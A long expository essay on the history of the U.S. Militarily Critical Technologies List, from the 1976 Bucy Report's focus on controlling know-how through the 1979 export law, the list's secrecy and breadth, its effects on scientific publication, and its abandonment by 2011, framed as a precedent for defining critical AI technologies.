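# The Militarily Critical Technologies List as a precedent for defining critical AI technologies

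## Why did the Bucy Report want to control know-how instead of products?

The Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL) was a technical reference to the technologies that the United States Department of Defense judged critical to American military superiority. The department maintained the list from 1980 until 2011. The law required the list to guide export licensing, but the licence requirements themselves were in a separate Commerce Department document. Governments that now want to define "critical" AI technologies face much the same task, and they can draw on three decades of experience with the MCTL.

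The idea behind the Militarily Critical Technologies List comes from *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written by a task force of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's outside advisory board. It is usually called the Bucy Report, after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. The Bucy Report argued that U.S. licensing officials were concentrating on finished products when they should have been guarding know-how, the detailed knowledge of how to design and manufacture a product, because know-how was what made a rival stronger.

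### Licensing before 1976

An export control is a legal requirement for government permission before certain goods, software or information go to foreign countries or persons. The United States used such controls in wartime from 1917 and made them routine in peacetime with the Export Control Act of 1949. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* connects the peacetime controls to NATO strategy. NATO could not match the Warsaw Pact in troops, so it relied on better weapons, which meant it had to develop new technology and keep its existing technology from the Pact.

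Refusing to sell a product does little good if an ally sells the same thing, so the United States coordinated its export controls with its allies through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom began work in January 1950 and grew to fifteen members, made up of Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. It was not based on a treaty and could not punish violations. Members agreed unanimously on lists of munitions, nuclear items and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), and each member applied the lists under its own law. A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a Communist country asked the others for an exception. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives an estimate of 149 items on the embargo list in March 1976, down from 285 during the Korean War.

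In the United States, the binding document was the Commerce Department's Commodity Control List, later the Commerce Control List. By 1979 it had about 200 entries in ten groups, from metalworking machinery to rubber. Most American exports left under a general licence, which required no application. The remaining 5 to 10 percent needed a "validated" licence, which officials had to approve. Reviewers at the Defense Department asked whether the item suited the buyer's stated civilian purpose, how hard it would be to divert to military use, and whether anyone would notice the diversion. Each answer depended on the particular product and buyer, so people called the method case-by-case review.

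Two developments strained it. One was détente, the easing of relations with the Soviet Union. Before 1970 the United States exported almost nothing to the Soviet Union, so officials had little reason to work out which knowledge needed protection, according to *Technology Transfer in a Changing National Security Environment* (Finkler, Boezer et al., 1990). But Congress rewrote the law in 1969 to encourage exports, and the annual value of the exceptions CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $185 million in 1975. In 1974 the members considered 1,380 requests and refused 12.

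The other reason was competition. In the early 1950s the United States could threaten to stop aid to any ally that sold strategic goods to the East. By 1976 its CoCom partners' trade in manufactured goods with Communist countries had reached about $19.6 billion, more than all the aid they had received in the Marshall Plan years, according to the General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (1979). West Germany supplied nearly a third of the Soviet Union's imports of Western machinery and equipment, and the United States less than a tenth. A control fails if the buyer can get a comparable item elsewhere, a problem officials call foreign availability. American reviewers were also slow. CoCom's rules gave a member 18 days to answer an exception request, and in the first half of 1977 the United States met this first deadline on 41 of 202 requests.

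### The panel and the list it did not write

The main task force had fifteen members, counting its secretary. Nine were officials from the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the CIA and the White House, and six came from companies. But four subcommittees did the detailed work, and industry dominated them. Executives chaired all four. The subcommittees on airframes, jet engines and instrumentation each had only one Defense official, alongside people from firms such as Boeing, General Electric and Hewlett-Packard. The fourth, on solid-state devices (semiconductors), included Gordon Moore, then executive vice president of Intel.

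The panel studied four industries, although its charter called for it to identify every technology area that deserved the greatest feasible protection. Bucy's covering memorandum states that the panel did not attempt this. The members hoped the Defense Department would use their four studies as models for others, and they believed that further studies would not change their main findings. The founding document of the critical technologies list therefore explains what such a list should contain but does not include one. The panel also left open whether its method would work in an industry unlike those four.

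### Know-how in three forms

All four subcommittees concluded that the essence of their technologies lay in "the detail of how to do things". The critical part was design and development for jet engines and manufacturing for semiconductors, while the airframe and instrumentation subcommittees stressed the experience of whole organisations, or "corporate memory". The panel argued that such detail is hard to acquire and seldom leaks by accident, but that people can teach it. No government can take back know-how once it has been transferred, and the receiving country can build on it for years.

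The Defense Science Board panel therefore wanted controls to concentrate on three kinds of export.

The Bucy Report considered the transfer of an array of design and manufacturing know-how the most serious kind. Such an array combines detailed instructions with enough teaching for the recipient to design, improve and produce a whole range of products. It quickly gives the recipient current American practice and the reasons behind it, so the recipient can continue without further help.

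The panel's next category was keystone equipment, meaning the one specialized machine a factory needs to make a military component when all the other machines are general-purpose and anyone can buy them. The panel gave computer-controlled processing, inspection and test equipment as frequent examples. A 1972 purchase illustrates the concern. The Soviet Union bought American precision grinding machines, which critics later alleged had let it make the fine ball bearings used in the guidance systems of multiple-warhead missiles.

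The remaining category was products that came with sophisticated instructions for operating, applying or maintaining them, such as large computers and jet engines. The panel was less alarmed about these because the know-how in a product usually dates from when it was designed.

### Seventeen ways to move a technology

If know-how is what matters, then the importance of a sale depends on how much the seller teaches the buyer. The panel ranked 17 mechanisms of transfer by their effectiveness in each of the four industries and found that the buyer learned more when the seller did more to help.

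| Score across the four industries | Mechanisms, from most to least effective |
|---|---|
| High in all four | Turnkey factories (the seller builds the plant and hands it over ready to run); licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchange with continuing contact |
| Between the extremes | Training in high-technology areas; processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how; documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
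| Low in all four | Licences without know-how; sale of products without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

The panel marked the top of the chart for tight control and the bottom for decontrol. It distrusted labels because the same label can cover very different transfers. Licences, for example, appear at three places in the ranking. A patent licence alone gives a company the right to make something but no help in making it, while a licence with two years of instruction can enable it to build an industry. The members called their ranking "obviously arbitrary" and were reassured that the four subcommittees agreed closely. That agreement is some evidence for the ranking, but the people who agreed had similar jobs, and the panel did not check the scores against a sample of past transfers.

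The Bucy Report ranked product sales low as a way of transferring technology partly because it held that reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how its maker built it) rarely reveals current design and manufacturing methods. Examining a chip under a microscope shows its circuit, but not the sequence of temperatures, chemicals and corrections that lets a factory produce the circuit reliably.

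The panel wanted officials to judge a finished product by what it lets its owner do, which it called the product's "intrinsic utility", rather than by the buyer's statement of intended use. A buyer can promise to use a general-purpose machine for one purpose and then use it for another. The panel also had little faith in safeguards such as inspection visits by the seller's staff, since these rely on a company to report on its own customer. OTA later described one safeguard in operation. The American supplier of a computer at the Kama River truck factory sent the Commerce Department long printouts of how the plant had used its machine time, but officials made only spot checks, if they analysed the printouts at all.

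### Buying time

The panel wanted to preserve lead time, the interval by which American capability is ahead of Soviet capability. It did not expect to keep any technology from the Soviet Union permanently. To estimate lead time, an official needs to know the other country's current manufacturing practice and how fast it is improving. Lead time shrinks quickly, and the gap tends to close even without any sales, because the leader has to work out each step alone, while the follower can use both its own work and whatever knowledge spreads through the world in the meantime.

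How a country should protect its lead depends on how it got ahead. Evolutionary advances are small improvements that come from practising a technology every day, while revolutionary advances are jumps based on a new concept. When both countries are on the same evolutionary track, the panel saw licensing as a continual compromise. Suppose, as an invented example, that a Soviet plant would master a process by itself in one year. Selling it the process now gives away one year of lead, which the trade may justify. If the plant would need eight years, the same sale gives the buyer the equivalent of a revolutionary advance, and the government should refuse.

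When the American lead came from a truly revolutionary advance, the panel wanted the government to hold back every key element of it. Secrecy is easiest at that point because few people know how to do the new thing, their employers know its value, and outsiders may need experience in an unfamiliar field before they can use what they get. The panel therefore concluded that export controls do most to slow the spread of fast-changing technologies, since too many people already know the methods in a mature field. The argument is plausible, but the panel supported it with schematic curves rather than measured lead times. It also conceded that nobody can predict revolutionary advances, which makes them hard to list in advance.

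### Five questions and two sales

The panel proposed five questions for everyday licensing decisions. Does the product have significant military utility in itself? Does it provide a critical manufacturing capability that supports strategic products? Does the transaction involve active steps to transfer technology? Does it convey technology in a form useful for design or manufacturing? Is the technology changing fast?

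Comparing two hypothetical sales, which do not come from the panel, illustrates how its questions work. One is a mid-sized business computer sold with ordinary manuals, and the other is a chip production line sold with a year of training for the buyer's engineers. The computer may have some military utility, depending on its performance, but it makes nothing, its seller teaches little, and taking it apart will not show the buyer how to build the next one. It gets a clear yes only on the question about speed of change. The production line has no military use in itself, but it gets a yes on four questions: it supplies a manufacturing capability, the training is an active transfer, the knowledge arrives in usable form, and the field moves fast. A reviewer looking for military hardware would worry about the computer and might approve the production line, while a reviewer using the panel's questions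 would worry more about the production line.

The computer is an imperfect example, however. The panel itself observed that owners of a large computer installation gain trained programmers and learn to manage complex systems, and that they can redirect those skills to military work. The panel did not weight its five questions or say how many yes answers should stop a sale.

### A bargain with two halves

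Along with tighter control of know-how, the Bucy Report recommended that the government stop controlling products with no direct military significance, drastically shorten the CoCom list, and answer 90 percent of licence requests within ten days. Commerce was receiving more than 200 requests for validated licences a day, and it seemed to the panel that officials gave them all equal attention, so product sales took up time needed to review transfers of know-how. The panel accepted that quick approvals would let some undesirable technology out, but thought this was worthwhile if reviewers could then look hard at the few dangerous transactions.

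The Bucy Report recommended giving neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland only the know-how that the United States would willingly give the Soviet Union directly. It recommended sharing the key elements of a revolutionary advance only with certain CoCom members. Any member that let such technology reach a Communist country would receive no more strategic know-how.

### Objections from 1976 to 1979

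OTA examined the proposal in 1979, by which time the Defense Department was trying to turn it into a list. Its analysts doubted the proposal's assumption that the set of critical technologies was small and fairly stable. Officials might hesitate to release anything from control, and the new list would end up as long as the old one. Some people welcomed the exercise because they expected fewer controls, and others because they expected more. OTA argued that whether a technology is critical is partly a matter of judgement, so experts could not settle this disagreement by gathering facts. A list could reduce the number of cases that needed close study, but reviewers would still have to ask who was buying and whether the buyer could get the technology elsewhere. Any list would also need constant revision because the leading edge moves quickly. This is a problem for the panel's theory, because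 controls should work best in fast-changing fields, where a written list goes out of date soonest.

OTA's evidence also suggests that the ranking of transfers does not always hold. The panel believed that the Soviet Union had the people, money and supporting industry to absorb the technology. Yet in most of the industries that had received significant Western technology, the Soviet lag had not shrunk much in fifteen years. The Volga car plant, a Western-built factory of the type at the top of the chart, had not transformed Soviet car-making, and the Soviet government was negotiating with Western firms to modernise other plants. OTA warned against assuming the same of the military sector, which got the best staff and equipment. Still, managers who have no reason to learn evidently learn less from a turnkey factory than its rank suggests.

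Know-how is harder to police than products, which customs officers can inspect. It can travel with students, visiting scientists, published papers and patents, channels that OTA judged to be mostly beyond government control. OTA noted that since about 1972 the Soviet "students" in American exchange programmes were usually experienced engineers, scientists and research managers, many of them studying semiconductors and computers. The Bucy panel saw part of this problem. It worried about American consultants and training in American laboratories, and it admitted that violations were hard to discover. It also didn't expect companies to guard their own secrets, because it had found in three of the four industries that some firms would sell know-how their competitors treated as proprietary.

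The licensing figures suggest that the government saw few exports of know-how. GAO counted 299 applications to export technical data in 1977, of which officials denied 3. They approved 50,737 export applications of all kinds that year. Applications for technical data were few partly because exporters needed a validated licence only to send it to Communist countries. The figures don't show whether little know-how was leaving or whether most of it left by routes that required no application. Controls were weaker in at least two other CoCom members, which had no law that allowed them to control technology at all.

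The panel that offered to release products seems to have known the costs of product controls at first hand, and may have given them more weight for that reason. The companies on its subcommittees sold aircraft, engines, instruments and chips, and a rule that freed most finished goods would have helped them. But the membership list is the only evidence of a conflict of interest, and some facts count against one. Officials outnumbered company people on the main task force, and the panel wanted to restrict joint ventures, licences and turnkey plants, which were earning money for firms in these same industries.

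A more telling complaint came from an export control official, who told GAO that the panel had seriously underrated product controls and that at least one of its questions could be used to defend almost everything on the CoCom list. If a single yes is enough to keep an item under control, very few items will be released. The Defense Department was also already retreating on reverse engineering. Its interim policy of August 1977 kept controls on products from which a buyer could extract critical technology, a group the panel had thought small. GAO concluded in March 1979 that the department risked promising more than it could deliver by presenting the plan as a simple trade of product controls for technology controls. Congress still wrote the panel's approach into the Export Administration Act later that year.

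## How did the law turn the idea into a list, and how did the list fare in the 1980s?

Section 5(d) of the U.S. *Export Administration Act of 1979* turned the Bucy panel's advice into a legal duty to write a list. The section has six clauses.

Clause 1 required the Commerce Department, in consultation with Defense, to revise its control list so that licence requirements covered militarily critical goods and technologies and, as far as the Act's other aims allowed, nothing else. This wrote into law the panel's proposal to lift controls on harmless products.

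Clause 2 gave the Secretary of Defense "primary responsibility" for developing the list of militarily critical technologies. The list was to emphasize the panel's three categories (arrays of know-how, keystone equipment, and goods sold with sophisticated know-how), which Congress copied almost word for word. A technology also had to meet two conditions. The countries subject to export controls, mainly the Soviet bloc, must not already possess it, and exporting it must permit a significant advance in a military system of at least one of them. This test was looser than it sounds, because Congress did not define "significant" and one improved weapon in one country was enough to meet the second condition.

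Clause 3 required a list "sufficiently specific to guide the determinations of any official" who handled export licences. Clause 4 gave the Pentagon until 1 October 1980, about a year, to finish a first version and publish it "in an appropriate form" in the Federal Register, the government's gazette. Clause 5 would make the list part of the binding Commodity Control List, and clause 6 required a yearly report to Congress.

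Clause 5 limited the merger by making it subject to section 5(c). Under that section, Defense could propose items for control, but an item went on the binding list only if the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense both agreed or, when they disagreed, if the President decided to include it. Defense could therefore call a technology critical on its own authority, but it needed the agreement of Commerce or the President to make exporters apply for a licence.

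The Act's foreign availability rule also required Commerce to drop a licence requirement if it found that a controlled country could get a comparable item from outside the United States, in enough quantity and quality to make the requirement ineffective. The President could overrule this on national security grounds, but Commerce then had to publish the reasons and the estimated economic cost.

This rule fitted badly with the test in clause 2, which depended on what the Soviet Union possessed, not what it could buy. For example, if no Soviet plant could make a certain machine tool but a Swiss firm would sell one, the tool would belong on the Pentagon's list, but Commerce would have to free it from licensing. Congress later amended clause 2 to exclude technology that controlled countries could get elsewhere. It also added a category for keystone equipment that would give insight into the design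 and manufacture of American military systems. That addition reflects a worry about reverse engineering, which the Bucy panel had thought rarely worked.

### Who wrote the list

The Pentagon contracted the drafting to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation. IDA set up technical working groups with members from industry, universities and government, as the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes. In later editions, the groups picked the measurable properties of each technology that mattered for military use and set a threshold for each property at which the technology became critical.

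A technology on the MCTL had to go through several more steps before its export required a licence. Task groups of government experts combined the MCTL with the existing control list and the wishes of other agencies to draft proposals for CoCom. A committee under the State Department then settled the American position, which needed the agreement of every CoCom member. These steps separated the experts who wrote the MCTL from the officials who had to apply the result to shipments.

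The Pentagon also had to work out how its own reviewers would use the list. Van Atta, Cauley and Gandle advised it on this in about 1981, in *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process*. They found that one deputy director received every licence case and chose which of the armed services would see it, and they doubted that his office could assess cases properly within the Act's new time limits. They compared five ways of sharing out the work, all assuming no extra staff. The main policy document was still the interim statement of August 1977, which predated the law.

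### A secret list goes public

The Pentagon drew up the first edition in 1980 and revised it every year, but kept the contents secret, so exporters could not check whether a technology was listed. Agencies could also restrict technologies that were not on the list, according to a 1980 Federal Register notice cited in *The Critical Technologies Approach* (Fogleman and Viator, 1990).

On 15 November 1984 the Defense Department released a public version. As Halloran (1984), in *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*, reported for the New York Times, an accompanying memorandum conceded that secrecy had "hindered the utility and application" of the list and had caused "unjustified fears" among academics about its scope. The public version had four parts:

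| Part | Examples |
|---|---|
| Know-how, in 20 categories | Semiconductors, undersea systems, particle beams, aircraft design, artificial intelligence |
| Keystone equipment | Machinery for making and inspecting filters, specialised machines for forming sheet metal |
| Keystone materials | Boron hydrides, high-temperature polymers, coatings that control the temperature of satellites |
| Know-how that accompanies other exports | Engineering analyses, specifications and designs |

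The department left out cryptography and nuclear power, along with its military reasons for listing each item.

Fogleman and Viator put the classified version of the list at more than 700 pages, with another 10,000 pages of supporting documents. A public edition from 1986 had 243 pages. David Wilson, who co-chaired a working group on export controls for the Pentagon and the universities, told Congress in 1983 that the list "seems to be a catalog of all technologies in the country today". A congressman said that it reportedly included cigar-making machines and mattress fillers.

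The law's test helps explain this breadth. An official of the Office of Technology Assessment testified that it was hard to identify any technology without military relevance, and a State Department official said much the same about new technologies. If almost every technology has some military use, a list of militarily useful technologies will be very long unless someone has to choose among them.

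The names that Halloran reported are also much too vague for a licensing officer to apply. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* quotes a more precise entry from the binding control list, for pulse modulators, which produce bursts of electrical power. The entry covered those with a peak power above 20 megawatts or pulses shorter than 0.1 microsecond. An officer could check both figures against the manufacturer's specifications, but "artificial intelligence technology" has no such figures to check. The control list had vague catch-all entries too, such as "other electronic and precision instruments". The classified MCTL did contain specifications, so Pentagon reviewers had more detail to work with than exporters did.

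Publication did not make the list's legal status clear. Only the control lists could require an export licence, but Halloran described this one as a list of technologies "that may not be exported" to the Soviet bloc. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, an article in the materials science journal MRS Bulletin, also wrongly stated that American controls prohibited the export of anything on it.

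### Why the merger stalled

Congress repeated its demand for a merger in 1985. Two years later, in the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, an expert panel called the idea "unwise and unworkable". The panel would accept merging items only one at a time, after CoCom had agreed to each new control. By then the classified MCTL had about 800 pages and did not rank its contents by importance. It reflected how little its compilers knew about what the Soviet Union needed. They also had not considered whether an entry was clear, whether the item was available abroad, or whether anyone could enforce a control on it. The panel thought the MCTL was useful as a reference for people drafting controls.

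The 1987 panel attributed part of the trouble to the Bucy Report. The report's criteria had "strong theoretical appeal", but they depended on words such as "critical", "revolutionary" and "keystone", about which experts disagreed widely. Although the working groups could settle how fast a chip was, they could not settle how much a faster chip mattered. OTA had warned of such disagreement in 1979, before the list existed.

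The Academies returned to the subject in 1991 and paid more attention to incentives. Nothing limited how many items the defence and intelligence agencies could propose, so they had a reason to list everything that might be useful to an adversary. They also didn't have to say how much each item mattered to them, so a senior official who wanted to trade one control against another could not learn whether the Pentagon cared more about supercomputers or advanced workstations. On this account, better technical experts would not have shortened the list, because its length came from the agencies' incentives.

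As a remedy, the National Academies proposed giving defence officials a fixed budget of points, perhaps 1,000. The officials would sort candidate items into groups, rank the groups by the need for control, and divide the points among them. If they spread the points evenly over 500 groups, to take an invented example, each would get two, and the President would see that none stood out. Advisers on trade and foreign policy would estimate the drawbacks of controlling each group, and a named decision-maker would then decide which groups to control.

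The 1991 panel also suggested that items drop off the CoCom list automatically eight years after a product with the same level of performance first shipped commercially, unless every member voted to keep them. It chose eight years because, on average, the West had not been able to keep a longer lead over the Soviet Union. The points scheme would have made the agencies reveal their priorities, though they would still have based the points on their own judgement of the threat.

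By 1991 the MCTL was the official starting point for reviewing the national security part of the Commodity Control List, but the two documents remained separate. More than a decade after the deadline for the first edition, there was still an advisory committee on implementing the MCTL, with members from industry and government.

### Were products released?

For most of the 1980s the government did not act on the Bucy panel's proposal to release products from control. GAO's *Export Control Regulation Could Be Reduced Without Affecting National Security* (1982) recommended identifying the few low-technology products that the Pentagon wanted to examine before export to Communist countries and freeing the rest from licensing. Both houses of Congress rejected this in favour of another GAO proposal. The control list grew from about 200 entries in 1979 to 240 by 1987.

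Applications for individual licences rose from 71,369 in fiscal 1981 to 122,606 in fiscal 1985. Much of the increase came from better compliance, since a customs crackdown had alerted many small exporters to rules they had been unknowingly breaking. But the 1987 panel also estimated that about 40 percent of American manufactured exports, excluding military equipment, were now shipped under validated licences.

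The panel's consultants examined a sample of 1,618 applications. Nine in ten were for sales to non-Communist countries, and about a third of those concerned goods so minor that a CoCom member could sell them even to the Soviet bloc without asking the others. Officials took about as long over applications for these minor goods as over those for more sensitive ones, so the panel found little sign that important technologies got more attention. A customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs".

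The foreign availability rule freed very few goods from control. By 1987, a new office in the Commerce Department had completed 44 investigations, including 20 into whether to lift an existing control. Only five of those 20 had led to published findings, three of which favoured loosening controls, on silicon wafer saws, a type of infrared sensor and floppy disks. The Pentagon had no deadline for reviewing the office's work, and the National Academies concluded that the Pentagon used the review to delay.

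In 1985 Congress provided some relief by letting exporters send less sensitive items to CoCom countries without applying. Six months later, 17 percent of sampled applications were still for exports that no longer required them. By 1989 the number of cases had dropped to about 81,000 a year, and officials rejected 484 of them, about 0.6 percent.

The MCTL could have supported removing many more items from export control. IDA compared 115 categories on CoCom's industrial list with the thresholds in the MCTL. It recommended deleting 10 percent of the categories and loosening another 60 percent, while 17 percent needed additional controls. Although the MCTL was long, it was narrower in many places than the controls in force. But taking an item off the MCTL did not oblige anyone to remove it from the binding lists, and the National Academies found in 1991 that many items absent from the MCTL were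 still controlled and that the U.S. government had not proposed removing them.

CoCom lifted controls on a large scale in June 1990, after Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe. It abolished 30 of its 116 categories and partly abolished 13 more. The White House bypassed the usual procedure, pressed the agencies constantly, and relied on a new Joint Chiefs of Staff study of how Western technology would help Soviet forces.

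### A guide to what scientists could say

The other half of the Bucy panel's bargain was tighter control of know-how, where the list had an effect the panel had not planned. American rules defined "export" so broadly that explaining a technique to a foreign visitor on an American campus could count. Information already public could go anywhere without an application, so the dispute was about whether the government could stop unclassified results from becoming public.

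From 1984 the Pentagon moved to restrict unclassified data from research it had paid for, if the subject fell within an MCTL category. Only companies certified by the government would receive such data. The Patent Office created a new secrecy order for unclassified inventions with military or space uses. The 1987 panel feared that officials would use the MCTL to decide which inventions to cover. The Pentagon also selected a shorter list of dual-use technologies from the MCTL and wanted to require validated licences for exporting the know-how, even to Western countries.

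Fogleman and Viator argued that agencies had used the MCTL to stop scientists from publishing, presenting, teaching or receiving information. They accepted the aim of protecting the American lead and thought the controls lawful. But they objected that scientists could not find out what the classified entries covered, while a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison, so a careful researcher would withhold more than the law required. They believed this would damage the open research that had produced the lead. In 1983 a U.S. Senate committee voted to add a statement supporting scientific communication to the export law.

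The Pentagon and its allies had evidence of a serious Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who led the campaign for tighter controls, told Congress in 1983 that every new Soviet weapons system owed something to Western technology or expertise. Admiral Bobby Inman of the CIA warned that Soviet collectors were seeking advanced chip technology from Western universities as well as commercial laboratories. But Inman also said, in testimony that Wallerstein and Snyder quote, that the Soviet effort had concentrated on illegal trade and on spying against defence contractors and technology firms. In documents that French intelligence obtained, Soviet officials estimated that 70 percent of the Western items they sought and acquired were already under some export control. That estimate supports enforcing existing controls more than it supports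 restricting scientific papers.

The 1987 panel opposed applying the whole MCTL to unclassified data because it thought open communication helped American technology more than Soviet technology. The United States would probably also have imposed such controls alone, since some CoCom governments could not legally control know-how. The panel did not dispute the Pentagon's right to control the militarily sensitive research it funded.

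The new controls on know-how stayed limited in practice. In 1985 Congress authorised a special licence for companies that regularly shared critical know-how with foreign partners, but the Commerce Department had still not put it into use by 1987. Firms went on sending most proprietary data to non-Communist countries without applying for a licence. According to Fogleman and Viator, by 1990 agencies were defining their powers more narrowly and public confrontations with scientists seemed to have ended.

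The Academies' 1991 panel doubted that much of this information could be controlled. It held that export controls work when an item has few suppliers and few users, and when officials can trace each one. Many kinds of software and technical know-how fail those conditions, including what engineers tell each other in conversation. A turnkey factory can still meet them, because few firms can build one and it is hard to hide.

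## Why did the list fall out of use?

Officials who decided export licences had largely abandoned the MCTL well before budget cuts ended the Pentagon's updates in 2011. They could ask an engineer about the item under review, and no rule made a licence depend on the list. Complaints about the list began soon after it was created. Most of the evidence comes from three government audits, published in 2006, 2013 and 2016.

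### Sections ten years old

By 2006 the MCTL had 20 sections, from aeronautics to weapons effects. The programme that maintained it had about $2 million a year and aimed to revise every section at least once in four years. To do that, the programme had to finish about five sections a year, but it finished one in fiscal 2004 and four in fiscal 2005. According to GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006), nine sections had not changed since 1996, including material on weapons, communications and biological warfare.

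The auditors also interviewed 19 of the 20 Pentagon offices that were supposed to check new entries. Each office had 30 days to comment on an update, and the programme counted silence as agreement. Programme officials thought the process was working well because reviewers seldom commented. But five reviewers told GAO that they never commented on the updates they received, and eight said that they or their organisations lacked the expertise to judge the contents. Nobody told the reviewers what had changed since the previous version. One reviewer did not know whether to decide if a technology needed control or to check the figures for accuracy.

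Ten years earlier, in 1996, the Air Force had told its export specialists, intelligence analysts and several other groups of staff not to use the MCTL for export decisions or for judging how important a technology was. They could still look things up in it. The Air Force described the list as out of date, although its last complete revision was that same year. The instruction was still in force when the auditors visited. A senior Navy official told the auditors that the list took a great deal of work and provided little value.

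The Defense Department accepted all of GAO's recommendations but planned nothing beyond what it had already done or decided to do. In 2005 it had written an improvement plan without involving the two agencies the list was mainly meant to help: Commerce and the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), which represents the Pentagon on export licences.

### More money, then much less

The department did more than it had promised. In fiscal 2007 it doubled the programme's budget to $4 million, and in October 2008 it issued a formal instruction on the list. The instruction directed DTSA to consult the list when processing licence requests. It also called for an objective, repeatable method of deciding what was critical and shortened the update cycle from four years to two.

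GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) counted more than 500 datasheets, each of which gave the thresholds for one type of technology. Lasers, optics and sensors had 78, and biomedical technology had two. To keep up with the new cycle, the working groups would have had to revise more than 250 datasheets a year. The groups had about 500 members, who took part voluntarily and often had more pressing work.

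Figures from the two GAO audits show that the extra money led to updates. The budgets are for fiscal years, but the updates are counted by fiscal year up to 2005 and by calendar year after that.

| Year | Programme budget | Sections updated |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | About $2 million | 1 |
| 2005 | About $2 million | 4 |
| 2009 | About $4 million | 15 |
| 2011 | About $4 million | 0 |
| 2012 | About $1.5 million | 1 |

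Updates to the list stopped in 2011, before the funding cut took effect. Programme officials expected less money starting in fiscal 2012 and decided to spend what they had on archiving unfinished research. The department disbanded the working groups. In 2012 it updated only the material on space systems, which it needed for a report to Congress on satellite parts.

In March 2011 officials had also taken the public version off the web so that nobody would base a decision on old content. They left the restricted version online with a warning that it was for information only. By the 2013 audit, no section met the two-year rule. The programme had revised four sections after 2009 but never released the revisions. The sections on information systems and information security, which are fast-changing fields, had each received one full update in six years.

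The DoD Inspector General (2016) judged the list "ineffective" after interviewing officials and reading their emails and background papers. Apart from the space section, the list had not changed since 2011, but staff were still supposed to use it under the 2008 instruction. The inspectors feared that some offices would rely on the outdated contents when deciding what to protect or release.

### Why licensing staff did without it

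In 2013, DTSA had 50 engineers who regularly consulted companies and the armed services. It also had an informal network of experts in defence firms and research laboratories. DTSA officials told GAO that these people knew about recent developments that a reference publication could not easily capture.

DTSA consulted many of the same experts as the MCTL. In 2006 it was already taking advice from specialists associated with IDA, the MCTL's contractor, some of whom may have worked on the list. In 2013 DTSA officials said that their in-house working groups drew on the same pool of expertise as the MCTL's groups. DTSA evidently trusted the kind of people who wrote the list but preferred to ask them directly, so the voluntary working groups were probably not the main problem.

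Suppose a company wants to sell an infrared sensor to a foreign laboratory. A datasheet can give the resolution at which such a sensor becomes critical, but the reviewer also needs to know whether the laboratory already owns a better sensor and whether a firm in another country has just started selling one. An engineer who follows the field may know both. OTA had warned in 1979 that a list would leave such questions open.

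The MCTL also did badly at the work a list can do. Commerce officials found it too broad to help with individual applications, as they had already complained in 1982. Officials at Commerce and in the Pentagon's anti-tamper programme, which makes weapons harder to reverse-engineer, thought more specific entries would require a classified edition. Such an edition might have helped government reviewers, but exporters could not have read it. Classification did not guarantee precision either, since the whole list was secret when Commerce first complained.

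Outdated entries added to the problem. In 2006 the chair of the electronics working group acknowledged that the MCTL still listed microprocessors as critical at performance levels that Commerce no longer controlled. A reviewer who followed the list would have worried about chips that the government had already decided to stop controlling.

The word "critical" still had no agreed meaning. One working group chair gave members a definition, while others let them use their own judgement. Two of the reviewers who were supposed to approve the results did not know how to comment because they did not know how to interpret "militarily critical". In 2005 another Pentagon office, using a different definition, finished a series of studies that named more than 1,400 critical technologies. GAO found that nobody had coordinated the two lists. Licensing staff complained to GAO more about the list's breadth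 and age than about definitions, but a vague definition makes it hard to keep a list short.

The MCTL was also weak because departments other than Defense controlled the binding lists. Commerce ran the Commerce Control List, and State ran the U.S. Munitions List, which covers weapons and other defence items. A Commerce official who ignored the MCTL faced no consequences. This does not explain why DTSA ignored it too, since DTSA was part of the Defense Department and had written orders to consult the list.

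The list seems to have fallen out of use mainly because licensing staff had a better source. The list's breadth and age made it easy to choose that source instead, and the split in ownership meant that neither Commerce nor State had to help repair the list.

### The offices that missed it

Other parts of the Pentagon did use the MCTL. The anti-tamper programme had complained in 2006 that the list was out of date, and built a broader tool for deciding which parts of a weapon needed protection. By 2013 that tool included the MCTL. A separate database used the list's categories to find weapons that contained the same or similar technology, so that technology protected in one programme would not be left exposed in another.

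The Defense Security Service, which tracked foreign attempts to obtain restricted technology, used the MCTL's categories to describe what foreign collectors were seeking. The list's broad descriptions made it useless for licensing but were all the service needed. When the updates stopped, the service found no suitable replacement and planned to write its own reference. A government-funded research centre told GAO that it still used the old MCTL to decide which findings it could publish, because it had found nothing as easy to use.

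These offices wanted different things from the list. Anti-tamper officials wanted more precise figures, and the counter-espionage staff did not. An Army export official had complained in 2006 that the list focused too much on components and materials and did not name specific systems. Even a fully current MCTL would have had trouble satisfying all of them.

An MCTL programme official objected that DTSA's use of informal advice left no record for later analysis and did not ensure that officials applied objective criteria or reached consistent answers. This criticism is serious because if two engineers disagree about similar sensors, one exporter may get a licence and another may not, and nobody may notice. Commerce and State told GAO that the end of the updates had not hindered their work, but they had not been using the list. Neither GAO audit compared the quality of officials' decisions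 with and without the list.

The MCTL had not met the same standard, though. Several working groups had relied on their members' personal judgement of what was critical, and the Pentagon did not require a repeatable method until 2008. A written list at least lets other people with access to it see and dispute that judgement.

### Would more money have saved it?

More money would probably have saved the MCTL as a reference work. Funding of $4 million a year had allowed the programme to increase its updates to 15 sections in 2009, and the Pentagon had planned to continue paying. The Department of Defense's fiscal 2011 budget sheet, *Militarily Critical Technology Support*, projected about $4.8 million for fiscal 2012, but the programme received $1.49 million. The sums were small for the Pentagon, and the anti-tamper and counter-espionage offices would have benefited.

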